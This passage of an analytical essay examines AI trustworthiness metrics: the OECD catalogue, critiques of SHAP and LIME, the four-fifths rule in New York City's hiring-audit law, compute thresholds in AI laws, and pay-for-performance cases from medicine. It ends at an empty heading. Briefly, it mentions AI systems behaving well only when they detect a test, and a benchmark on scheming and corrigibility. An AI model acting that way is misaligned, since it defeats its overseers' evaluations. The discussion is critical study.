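The OECD's description of the process says its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but a disclaimer on the same page says the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". Both statements can be true if staff check how an entry describes a metric but do not test whether the metric works. The disclaimer also protects the OECD from blame for other people's products.

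Even the descriptions contain mistakes. The OECD defines "faithfulness" as the share of claims in a model's answer that the supplied text supports. If a chatbot summarizes a report in ten claims and the report supports eight of them, the score is 0.8. But the entry later says the metric shows whether an explanation reflects the true causes of a model's output, which is a different property with the same name. A chatbot could summarize the report perfectly and still give a false account of how it produced the summary.

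Other entries describe a metric in its inventors' own words. The OECD's entry for a fairness metric that compares true positive rates reproduces what appears to be the abstract of the original paper, including the phrase "we propose". Readers get the inventors' case for the metric without an independent assessment.

### What the listed metrics cover

The OECD sorts entries by 11 objectives: data governance and traceability, digital security, environmental sustainability, explainability, fairness, human agency and control, performance, privacy, robustness, safety, and transparency. There is no published count of metrics by objective, but a partial count is possible. The table sorts the 20 metrics shown on one page of the OECD list in November 2025, using their descriptions instead of the OECD's labels.

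| What the metric does | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a model or its outputs | 9 | SHAP, LIME |
| Measures bias or differences between groups | 3 | Demographic disparity |
| Estimates the value of training data | 3 | Beta Shapley, Data Banzhaf |
| Other | 5 | Hellinger distance, which compares two probability distributions |

These 20 metrics are not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the catalogue. The metrics still show that the OECD lists many methods in a field that NIST put in its lowest tier of readiness.

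In April 2025, Helmer, Stein and colleagues counted metrics in a different part of the catalogue for *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*. They filtered for metrics used to monitor systems that generate content, and kept 17 that suited language models. The OECD had labelled two of the 17 as concerning fairness and none as concerning transparency, privacy or digital security.

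Such counts depend on labels that may be unreliable. The 17 metrics include faithfulness and attack success rate, the share of attacks on a model that succeed. According to the OECD's descriptions, faithfulness addresses transparency and attack success rate addresses digital security. Either the OECD changed the labels after April 2025 or its labels and descriptions disagree.

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2026) counted 938 tools in the catalogue on July 17, 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The researchers suggest that people build tools for whatever is easiest or most in demand. The counts fit that explanation, but they would look the same if people had built many security tools that were never submitted or that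 the popularity cutoff excluded.

### Honesty, deception and correction

Searches of the catalogue in 2026 for honesty, deception, truthfulness and corrigibility (a system's acceptance of correction) found no metric for any of them. This is good evidence that such metrics are not prominent, but weaker evidence that there are none, because a search can miss an entry that uses different words.

Faithfulness was the closest match to honesty, but it is scored only against the supplied text. A model that accurately repeats a false document scores 1, while one that corrects the document from its own knowledge loses points. Attack success rate measures resistance to outsiders, and an agent that resists every attack could still misreport its own work. Helmer and colleagues included a detector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but they found it in a testing tool's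 documentation, outside the catalogue. The word "alignment" appears in the OECD entry for garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses.

Researchers have produced measures that could fill some of these gaps. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents a benchmark of 904 scenarios covering categories including honesty, corrigibility and scheming. The scenarios give models conflicting instructions and simulated tools, and human raters judged them realistic. Realism is only part of construct validity, since a model might behave differently in actual use. The paper appeared seven months after Papers with Code closed, too late to enter the catalogue automatically.

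### The World Privacy Forum's review

The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, reviewed tools that governments and international organizations offer for assessing AI. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, reported that more than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated the four-fifths rule, SHAP or LIME, all of which researchers have criticized. According to Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, the review covered 18 tools in detail, so that share is seven tools.

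Andrews describes the tools as having "critical flaws", which is a stronger claim than the count supports. The count included tools that only mentioned one of the measures. For example, a 2021 paper by India's policy think tank NITI Aayog referred briefly to SHAP and LIME. Kaye and Dixon drew on published criticism and interviews with experts, and did not measure how often the tools led to bad decisions.

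They also looked at the OECD catalogue, which Dixon had helped to create. They write in the main text that at least 12 items used or cited the criticized measures, but they list 15 in their notes, the same figure Andrews gives. Three of the 15 were fairness tools based on the four-fifths rule: Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and Black Box Auditing. The other 12 used SHAP, LIME or related methods. Two of those, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate the value of training data, so objections to SHAP as an explanation of predictions do not directly apply to them.

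Fifteen entries is a small number for a catalogue that had more than 900 tools two years later. The review is better evidence of disputed methods getting through the OECD's process than of faults in most of the catalogue.

### How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction

SHAP, introduced around 2017, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It uses a rule from the theory of cooperative games that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in 1951 to divide a group's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and each receives its average contribution over every order in which they could join:

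$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(\text{earlier inputs and } i) - v(\text{earlier inputs})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $v$ is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in brackets are known. For example, a loan model uses income and debt, and its average predicted risk of default is 20%. For one applicant, knowing only the low income raises the prediction to 30%, knowing only the high debt raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 70%.

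| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 points | 40 points |
| Debt first | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 20 points | 30 points |

The two values add up to 50 points, exactly the gap between the applicant's 70% and the average of 20%. This property is a large part of SHAP's appeal. SHAP also works with any type of model, and its documentation is easy to follow.

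The values are easy to misread, however. The 20 points for low income are an average of its effect when the model is given the applicant's high debt and its effect when it is not. When the model is given the debt, leaving out income lowers the prediction by 30 points, to 40%. An adviser might miss this and tell the applicant that low income is responsible for 20 points of risk. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately say what the values meant. Some trusted the tools because they were popular.

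The values also depend on what the developer counts as an input. If the loan model receives income twice, as a monthly and a yearly figure, its predictions need not change, but the SHAP value of each income figure falls to about 8 points and the value of debt rises to 33. A lender could play down one factor by splitting it into several. The calculation also takes a lot of computing power, because 30 inputs have more than a billion possible combinations, so software often uses approximations.

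LIME, introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, perhaps with a little more income or a little less debt, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple formula to these predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real applicant. The formula is typically linear, and its slopes are the explanation.

A straight line can misrepresent a complicated model. Suppose the predicted risk jumps from 20% to 70% once debt passes half of yearly income, and the applicant's debt is at 55%. LIME may report that risk rises steadily with debt, which suggests that paying off a little would lower the risk a little. But the predicted risk stays at 70% until the debt falls to 50% of income, where it drops to 20%. LIME also alters the copies at random, so running it again can give a different explanation for the same applicant. A developer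 can make the result repeatable by fixing the random draw, but the explanation still depends on which draw was fixed.

Critics have also shown that people can manipulate LIME's explanations. The altered copies may look unlike real applicants, so a dishonest lender could build a model that detects the copies and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people. This is adversarial Goodhart, and it resembles an AI system behaving well only when it detects a test.

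These objections are strongest when someone uses SHAP or LIME to justify a decision that affects a person. For such decisions, some researchers recommend models simple enough to understand directly. The objections matter less when a developer wants a quick hint about why a model is making mistakes and can test the hint afterward. A useful catalogue entry would distinguish between these uses.

### The OECD's reply

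Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organization was aware of the concerns and agreed with them. Perset said the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. It was working on a way for people to report problems with an entry.

Little appears to have changed since then. In July 2026, the OECD's account of how it keeps the catalogue accurate did not mention a way to report problems, although metric entries have a "Modify this metric" link. SHAP and LIME were both still listed in November 2025. The catalogue's summary describes SHAP values as a "theoretically sound approach" to interpreting complex models. That is defensible as a description of Shapley's mathematics, but it leaves out the practical objections.

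### A listing as a credential

A catalogue entry has no legal force, but companies can use it in marketing. Holistic AI, which sells AI audits and software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products, then called them "approved tools". One was an audit for compliance with New York City's law on hiring software. A customer who read only the announcement could reasonably think that the OECD had tested the audit, although the OECD denies this in its disclaimer.

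Educators with nothing to sell can give the same impression. A course page from AI Singapore, a national research program, says that such a catalogue can provide "guidelines and standards for AI developers to follow". Both examples show how a metric could gain some of the OECD's authority without anyone at the OECD deciding that it should, though neither shows that a buyer chose a product because of its listing.

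### Has the catalogue changed what AI labs optimize?

There is no evidence that the catalogue has changed what the developers of the most advanced AI models optimize. Some entries suggest that the developers influence the catalogue instead. In June 2026 the OECD added an entry for Amazon's Nova Premier model. The entry describes tests that Amazon had already run, under its own safety framework, for risks such as weapons development and cyberattacks.

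The lack of an effect would be unsurprising, since no regulator or large buyer is known to reward good scores on metrics because the catalogue lists them. Many of the metrics are also hard to optimize. SHAP and LIME, for instance, explain individual predictions and don't produce an overall score for a developer to raise. Policy writers can also overlook the catalogue. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's own AI website, recommends building on NIST's draft standards and another OECD reporting scheme but doesn't mention the catalogue.

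Helmer and colleagues provide a rough check on whether listing a metric leads to its use. Of the 17 catalogue metrics they studied, eight were not available in any of the 23 monitoring tools they examined. Their review mostly excluded commercial products with closed documentation, so some of the eight may be available elsewhere. Still, the listing had evidently not led the makers of these tools to add those metrics, and a developer using these tools would have had to write new software to use them.

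Governments and smaller companies may rely on the catalogue more than frontier labs do, because they have fewer specialists to choose metrics for them. But the catalogue's influence on them is still hard to establish. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, mentions Aequitas in its guidance on fairness. Aequitas came out in 2018, four years before it entered the catalogue, so the regulator could easily have found it elsewhere.

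## Metrics written into law: a hiring-bias ratio and training-compute thresholds

A developer can ignore a metric in the OECD catalogue without legal risk until a legislature or government buyer relies on it, which can happen without any change to the document the metric came from. This has happened with the four-fifths rule, which compares hiring rates, and training compute, which counts the operations used to build a model.

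### How voluntary documents gain legal force

A safe harbor protects companies from certain legal claims if they follow a named document. For example, a 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defense in data breach lawsuits. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's chapter *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business needs a written security program, which can follow the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards instead of a NIST framework. Participation is voluntary, but businesses that don't take part can't use the defense.

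When NIST or ISO revises a framework, businesses have a year to adopt the new version before the old one loses its legal value. But NIST or ISO has to act first, and NIST took 13 years to drop its password estimate. The arrangement also means that Ohio's legislators have accepted in advance whatever those bodies write next. Choi doubts that NIST's frameworks can give courts an objective standard of care, because they rule out so little. A court could more easily apply a metric with a pass mark, but a bad metric would also do more harm.

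Government budgets and purchasing can also turn voluntary guidance into requirements. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes how this happened to the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST published as voluntary guidance in 2014. In 2016 federal officials reorganized agencies' annual security audits around it. The next year the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contracts then spread it to private companies, and several states followed Ohio in writing it into safe harbors.

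Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012. The administration drafted a bill to make it enforceable in 2015 but found no sponsor in Congress. Liu's explanation is that the government was not Facebook's customer and had no budget to withhold. Two cases are too few to confirm this, and political division over privacy may also have mattered. If Liu is right, metrics will become fixed first for the AI products that governments buy.

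A statute can also cite a document directly, as the EU does with harmonised standards. Colorado's 2024 AI law let companies show reasonable care by running a risk program consistent with NIST's AI framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). But the governor signed a law repealing and replacing it on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the risk programs and the duty of care, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

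Texas law includes a defense that cites NIST's guidance on generative AI, and lawyers disagree about what the defense covers. DLA Piper (2025) treated substantial compliance with the guidance as enough. In *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon read the defense more narrowly, as protecting a company only if it discovers the violation itself and also follows a recognized framework. Under the narrower reading, a company gains much less by adopting NIST's guidance.

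### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted common guidelines on how employers select workers. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice works against that group. Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. The impact ratio is

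$$\frac{20\%}{30\%} = 0.67$$

which is below 0.8, so the rule flags the employer.

The agencies meant this as a rule of thumb, and their guidelines allow for small samples. If the employer had hired three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. The rule can also miss real differences. Selection rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.9, yet with 10,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

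For reasons like these, courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. Even a significant gap doesn't settle a case, because the employer can still argue that the practice serves a business need, and the court may have to consider whether a less discriminatory one exists. "Disparate impact" is the legal name for this whole inquiry.

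A 2015 computer science paper defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favorable outcomes is at most 80% of the majority's. Watkins and colleagues traced how this definition departed from the 1978 employment rule. A low ratio now defined discrimination rather than serving as evidence of it, and the test applied to any decision, not only employment. The minority was also compared with the majority instead of with the most successful group. If an employer selects 20% of the majority and 30% of the minority, the 1978 rule gives a ratio of 0.67 and flags the employer, while the 2015 formula gives 1.5 and does not.

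Software then spread the threshold. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% cutoff. The developers of one, Audit-AI, called the cutoff a legal requirement. A tutorial for IBM's AI Fairness 360 applied it to medical spending, and the developers of Aequitas applied it to error rates. Both toolkits are in the OECD catalogue. Fairlearn suggested no cutoff, so one data scientist who used it took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360.

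People had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times, though download counts don't show how many users relied on the cutoff or what they used it for. Many of the toolkits also included a technique for altering data until the ratio meets the cutoff, which is a clearer warning sign. A developer could use it to reach 0.8 without finding out why the groups' results differed, which is how a Goodhart effect begins.

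### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have them independently audited every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

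For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This may not match how the employer uses the scores. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are from the first group, the selection rates are 8% and 2%, a ratio of 0.25.

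The law's reach is also uncertain. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. Employers initially decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%). An employer with no covered tool has nothing to post, so these figures do not measure compliance. Outsiders cannot distinguish such an employer from one that is breaking the law or one that has decided its tool falls just outside the definition. Some employers also put their reports where the students might not have looked.

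Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published up to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier study, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8.

The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of such audits would have at least one low ratio. An employer could therefore truthfully emphasize the 96% figure while a critic emphasized the 53% figure.

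Missing data makes both figures less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 28 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, while the most successful group's rate is 30%, giving a ratio of 0.93. If another 25 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, its rate would fall to 22.4% and the ratio to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of worst case for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

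Some published figures had little to do with hiring. Auditors may use invented test data when they lack enough real data, and 16% of the reports were based on such data. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share the same results.

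The law set no pass mark, but auditors can create one in practice. One auditor labelled results green, yellow or red, and gave green to every result for a tool tested only on invented data. Another stated whether tools had "passed", even where most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from the second firm in which a tool had failed.

### The comptroller's audit

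In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already reviewed, finding one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, so the small number of real complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

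The 17 potential violations also don't give a violation rate for New York employers. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists covered companies that had posted audits, so the sample left out every employer that had posted nothing. (Timko and Schmidt wrote the article for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits.) The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to study why complaints were so rare.

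Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Did the law change hiring tools?

Local Law 144 increased disclosure a little. Employers and vendors posted dozens of reports, which allowed researchers to find the flaws in these audits. Nobody knows whether the tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. The reports had no version numbers, so the researchers could not tell whether a ratio differed because the tool had changed or only because the applicants had. Some employers had also overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

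Other employers may have responded by giving up the tools. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some were avoiding them even though the city was not enforcing the law. Giving up the tools would reduce the number of biased ones in use without improving any of them, and applicants might face biased human recruiters instead.

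A better study would use employers' own applicant records to compare New York employers with similar ones in another city, such as Chicago, before and after July 2023. Even this could miss an effect, because a vendor that improved its software for New York would probably sell the same version in Chicago, and hiring in both cities would improve together. Published ratios cannot replace such records, because employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law does not cover them and publish nothing.

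Nearly every audit covered only the categories the law requires, which exclude disability and age. This is consistent with crowding out, but employers might never have tested for those kinds of bias. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying helped keep such categories out of the law, so part of the gap arose before there was a score to optimize.

The ratio has not become standard across the country either. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, draw on laws such as New York City's but require notices to applicants and workers instead of bias audits, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Courts there may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, so a company could still benefit from calculating the ratio voluntarily.

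### Why legislators count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a standard language model, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. With 20 trillion tokens it takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which puts it over the threshold in the EU AI Act.

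Legislators were trying to identify models that might be dangerous, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. No agreed test for this existed, but compute could be measured. A developer can estimate it before training starts and check it against hardware records afterward. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms. Developers also can't lower the count by making a model do badly on a test.

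The American threshold of $10^{26}$ began as a stopgap in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to trigger reporting duties until the Commerce Department could define better criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states went on to adopt the threshold. It had already appeared in a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, with the same threshold, and New York used it in the RAISE Act. This looks like lock-in, though a shared threshold also saves developers from tracking a different one in each state.

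| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $10^{25}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
| Main consequence of crossing it | Regulators presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. |
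| Exceptions | The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. | No similar procedure |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member governments object | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency starting in 2027 |

### Capable models below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. California's threshold therefore no longer covers all of the most capable models.

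California's law may still apply to Anthropic, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and "most" allows for exceptions. But when a developer releases a model below the threshold, SB 53 does not require the release report or the summary of catastrophic risks, although the developer can publish them anyway. The models Kaplan described could still be covered in Europe, since a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations is at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's.

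The laws also differ in which computation counts toward the total. California includes later fine-tuning and other major modifications. The EU's legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that the total should also include computation used to generate artificial training data. A developer that used a large model to produce training text for a smaller one might therefore have a higher total in Europe than in California.

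Any fixed threshold will become less effective as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Matching a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute.

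The best defense of these thresholds is that they were meant only as a first filter. Crossing one leads to closer scrutiny, not a finding that the model is dangerous, so a false alarm means some extra testing and paperwork for the developer. Missing a dangerous model could be far worse. The EU is better prepared for that mistake because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold without changing the threshold itself. California's legislators would have to amend the law, and the model might have been in use for months by then.

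Kaplan's statement is good evidence that compute has become a weaker proxy for capability, but it is not evidence that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation, because developers want cheaper training regardless of the law. If developers were avoiding the threshold, one would expect unusually many models just below $10^{26}$ operations and few just above it, with no such gap before the laws passed. Detecting this pattern would require accurate compute figures, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. An estimate of twice the true figure would put a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations well above the threshold.

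## Comparison studies from medicine, schools and car safety

New York's hiring law is hard to evaluate because nobody kept comparable records of hiring tools from before it took effect. Researchers in medicine, education and car safety have had better data. In four cases they could compare something an official metric covered with something it left out, and in all but the car case they also had data from before the metric.

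### Antibiotics within four hours

In 2004, US hospitals began publicly reporting how often they gave pneumonia patients an antibiotic within four hours of arrival. Hospitals had to report the figures to get their full yearly payment increase from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. Many other payers created similar measures, according to Today's Hospitalist (2008).

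The case for the metric rested on two large studies of past Medicare patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, summarizes them in its specification sheet *Initial Antibiotic Received Within 4 Hours of Hospital Arrival*. The first study linked antibiotics within eight hours to a 15% relative reduction in deaths within 30 days (for example, from 10 deaths per 100 patients to 8.5). The second, published in 2004, found the same reduction for antibiotics within four hours. Because the result was the same for both time limits, the studies are weak support for choosing four hours. Neither study assigned patients to early or late treatment, so hospitals that acted quickly may also have been better in other ways. Several smaller studies that followed patients forward in time did not consistently find the benefit.

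*Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (Wachter et al., 2008) uses the rule as a case study of a flawed metric. Critics had objected that the rule pressed doctors to give antibiotics before they were sure of the diagnosis. The paper's first recommendation is to be very cautious about applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients without one.

The way hospitals calculated the score made this problem worse. Suppose 100 people arrive with coughs and breathlessness, and 20 of them have pneumonia. Doctors diagnose 15 of the 20 within four hours and the other five later that day. If they give antibiotics only to patients they have diagnosed, the hospital scores 75%, which was also the US average in *An analysis of clinical process measures for acute healthcare delivery in Appalachia*. If they give everyone antibiotics on arrival, the hospital scores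 100%. The 80 people who took antibiotics without having pneumonia don't affect the score, which counts only patients diagnosed with pneumonia.

O'Reilly (2008) reported on a study of one hospital in which doctors under pressure from public reporting were 39% more likely to misdiagnose patients as having pneumonia. A study published the year before in the journal *Chest* had similar results.

National data were more reassuring. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) compared 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms at 385 hospitals before and after reporting began. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among patients diagnosed with pneumonia, antibiotic use rose from 70% to 78%.

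The researchers also checked whether rushing to treat pneumonia delayed care for people with other conditions, as *Pay for performance for antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (2006) had warned it could. Average waits grew by 11 minutes for respiratory patients and by 6 minutes for everyone else, so hospitals were evidently not moving respiratory patients ahead of others. Hospitals with higher timing scores had shorter waits for all patients.

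However, this study could easily have missed an increase in misdiagnosis. Wrong diagnoses of pneumonia are common even without a four-hour rule. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found them in 12% of 17,290 patients treated in Michigan. If 12% of the national study's pneumonia diagnoses were wrong before reporting began, they made up 1.2% of visits, and a 39% increase would have added only half a percentage point. The researchers could not distinguish a change that small from chance, and their data did not record whether a diagnosis was correct.

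Bonuses may also explain part of the disagreement. The national study examined the effects of public reporting in general. An earlier study examined hospitals that had volunteered for a program that paid bonuses for good timing scores. In that program, hospitals with higher scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and chronic lung disease, who did not need them for those conditions.

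The National Quality Forum, which endorses health care measures, replaced the four-hour limit with a six-hour one in April 2007. The revised measure also excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. But Medicare had written the old limit into its payment rules and could not drop it until the next rule came out, as Poyer (2008) explained in *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*. Hospitals kept reporting against the old limit until the end of 2008. Medicare later removed the six-hour measure too, and the Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History* lists that removal under 2012.

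The researchers who ran the national study wrote that their results did not support the revision. On the other side, a 2011 study by Quattromani, Powell and colleagues found no association between hospitals' timing scores and deaths in hospital. The medical blogger nst (2011) cited it in *When quality measures go bad*. Pines (2009), writing for emergency physicians, called the evidence for the metric inconsistent.

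Of the four cases, this is the closest match to premature standardization. Officials had evidence that speed might help people known to have pneumonia, but they applied the rule in emergency departments, where doctors did not yet know who had it. Researchers have since developed measures of the opposite error, excessive treatment. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* describes two that count unnecessarily long or broad antibiotic treatment. The researchers tested them on data from two academic medical centers and 109 veterans' health care systems. They checked that the measures agreed with patients' charts, but this does not show that better scores lead to healthier patients.

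### Paying British family doctors for measured care

In April 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to 25% of family doctors' income to published targets. A practice earned points for tasks such as checking the blood pressure of its diabetic patients. For most targets, it started earning points once it had reached 40% of eligible patients and stopped earning more at a set maximum.

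Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, studied 23 activities that earned payments and 19 that did not. They used the electronic records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years before the scheme and compared it with what doctors actually did.

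In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose significantly above their trends. The largest increases, of more than 30 percentage points, were in recording whether patients smoked. By the third year, only 14 of the paid activities were still above trend. The unpaid activities showed no overall change at first, but by the third year 11 of the 19 were significantly below trend.

Care could fall below trend without getting worse. Doctors earned money for testing cholesterol in patients with coronary heart disease, but not in patients with peripheral arterial disease, which narrows the arteries to the limbs.

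| Patients with a recent cholesterol test | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2006–07, projected | 2006–07, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease (paid) | 41% | 62% | 93% | 89% |
| Peripheral arterial disease (unpaid) | 16% | 31% | 64% | 54% |

Both rates rose a great deal but ended below the projection. The paid test had little room left to improve, which could explain its shortfall. The unpaid test had plenty of room, so its 10-point shortfall is better evidence of crowding out, though the early rate of improvement might have slowed even without the scheme.

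Doran and colleagues could not rule this out, because the scheme began everywhere at once and left no practices for comparison. But they checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, which was also before any payments, and the predictions were close. Critics suggested that doctors had only changed what they wrote down, or had come to see the unpaid activities as less important. Doran (2011) replied that laboratories mostly send test results to practices' computers electronically, so doctors' recording habits would not affect those figures. Clinical guidelines recommended all 42 activities, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just as the payments began.

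*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The median paid activity was 6.1 percentage points above its trend after one year but only 0.7 points above after three. The median unpaid activity was exactly on trend after one year and 1.9 points below after three. The figures for unpaid activities all come from the study by Doran and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm it.

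Ho and colleagues also found signs of a Goodhart effect. Blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were lower than readings at other times of year, and tended to be at the payment target. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, though other programs may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered did not fall faster than expected from trends in similar countries.

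When the payments stopped, performance dropped. Three years later, the median across 31 activities was 12.8 points below the expected level. Some of this evidence includes the comparison group that was missing in 2004, because Scotland abolished the scheme in 2016 and England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that several checks on people with serious mental illness changed immediately when payments ended, and again when payments resumed. Payments clearly influenced recorded care, although some of the drop may only mean that doctors stopped recording care they still gave.

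The payments for 28 clinical targets were also unrelated to published estimates of how much each target would improve patients' health, according to *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*. The government removed many targets in 2014, and England permanently retired 32 more for 2025/26, according to Pulse's *Large chunk of QOF retired to fund global sum*. But the scheme still operates outside Scotland, and the BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) lists two new obesity targets among the latest changes in England.

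### Teaching time in American schools

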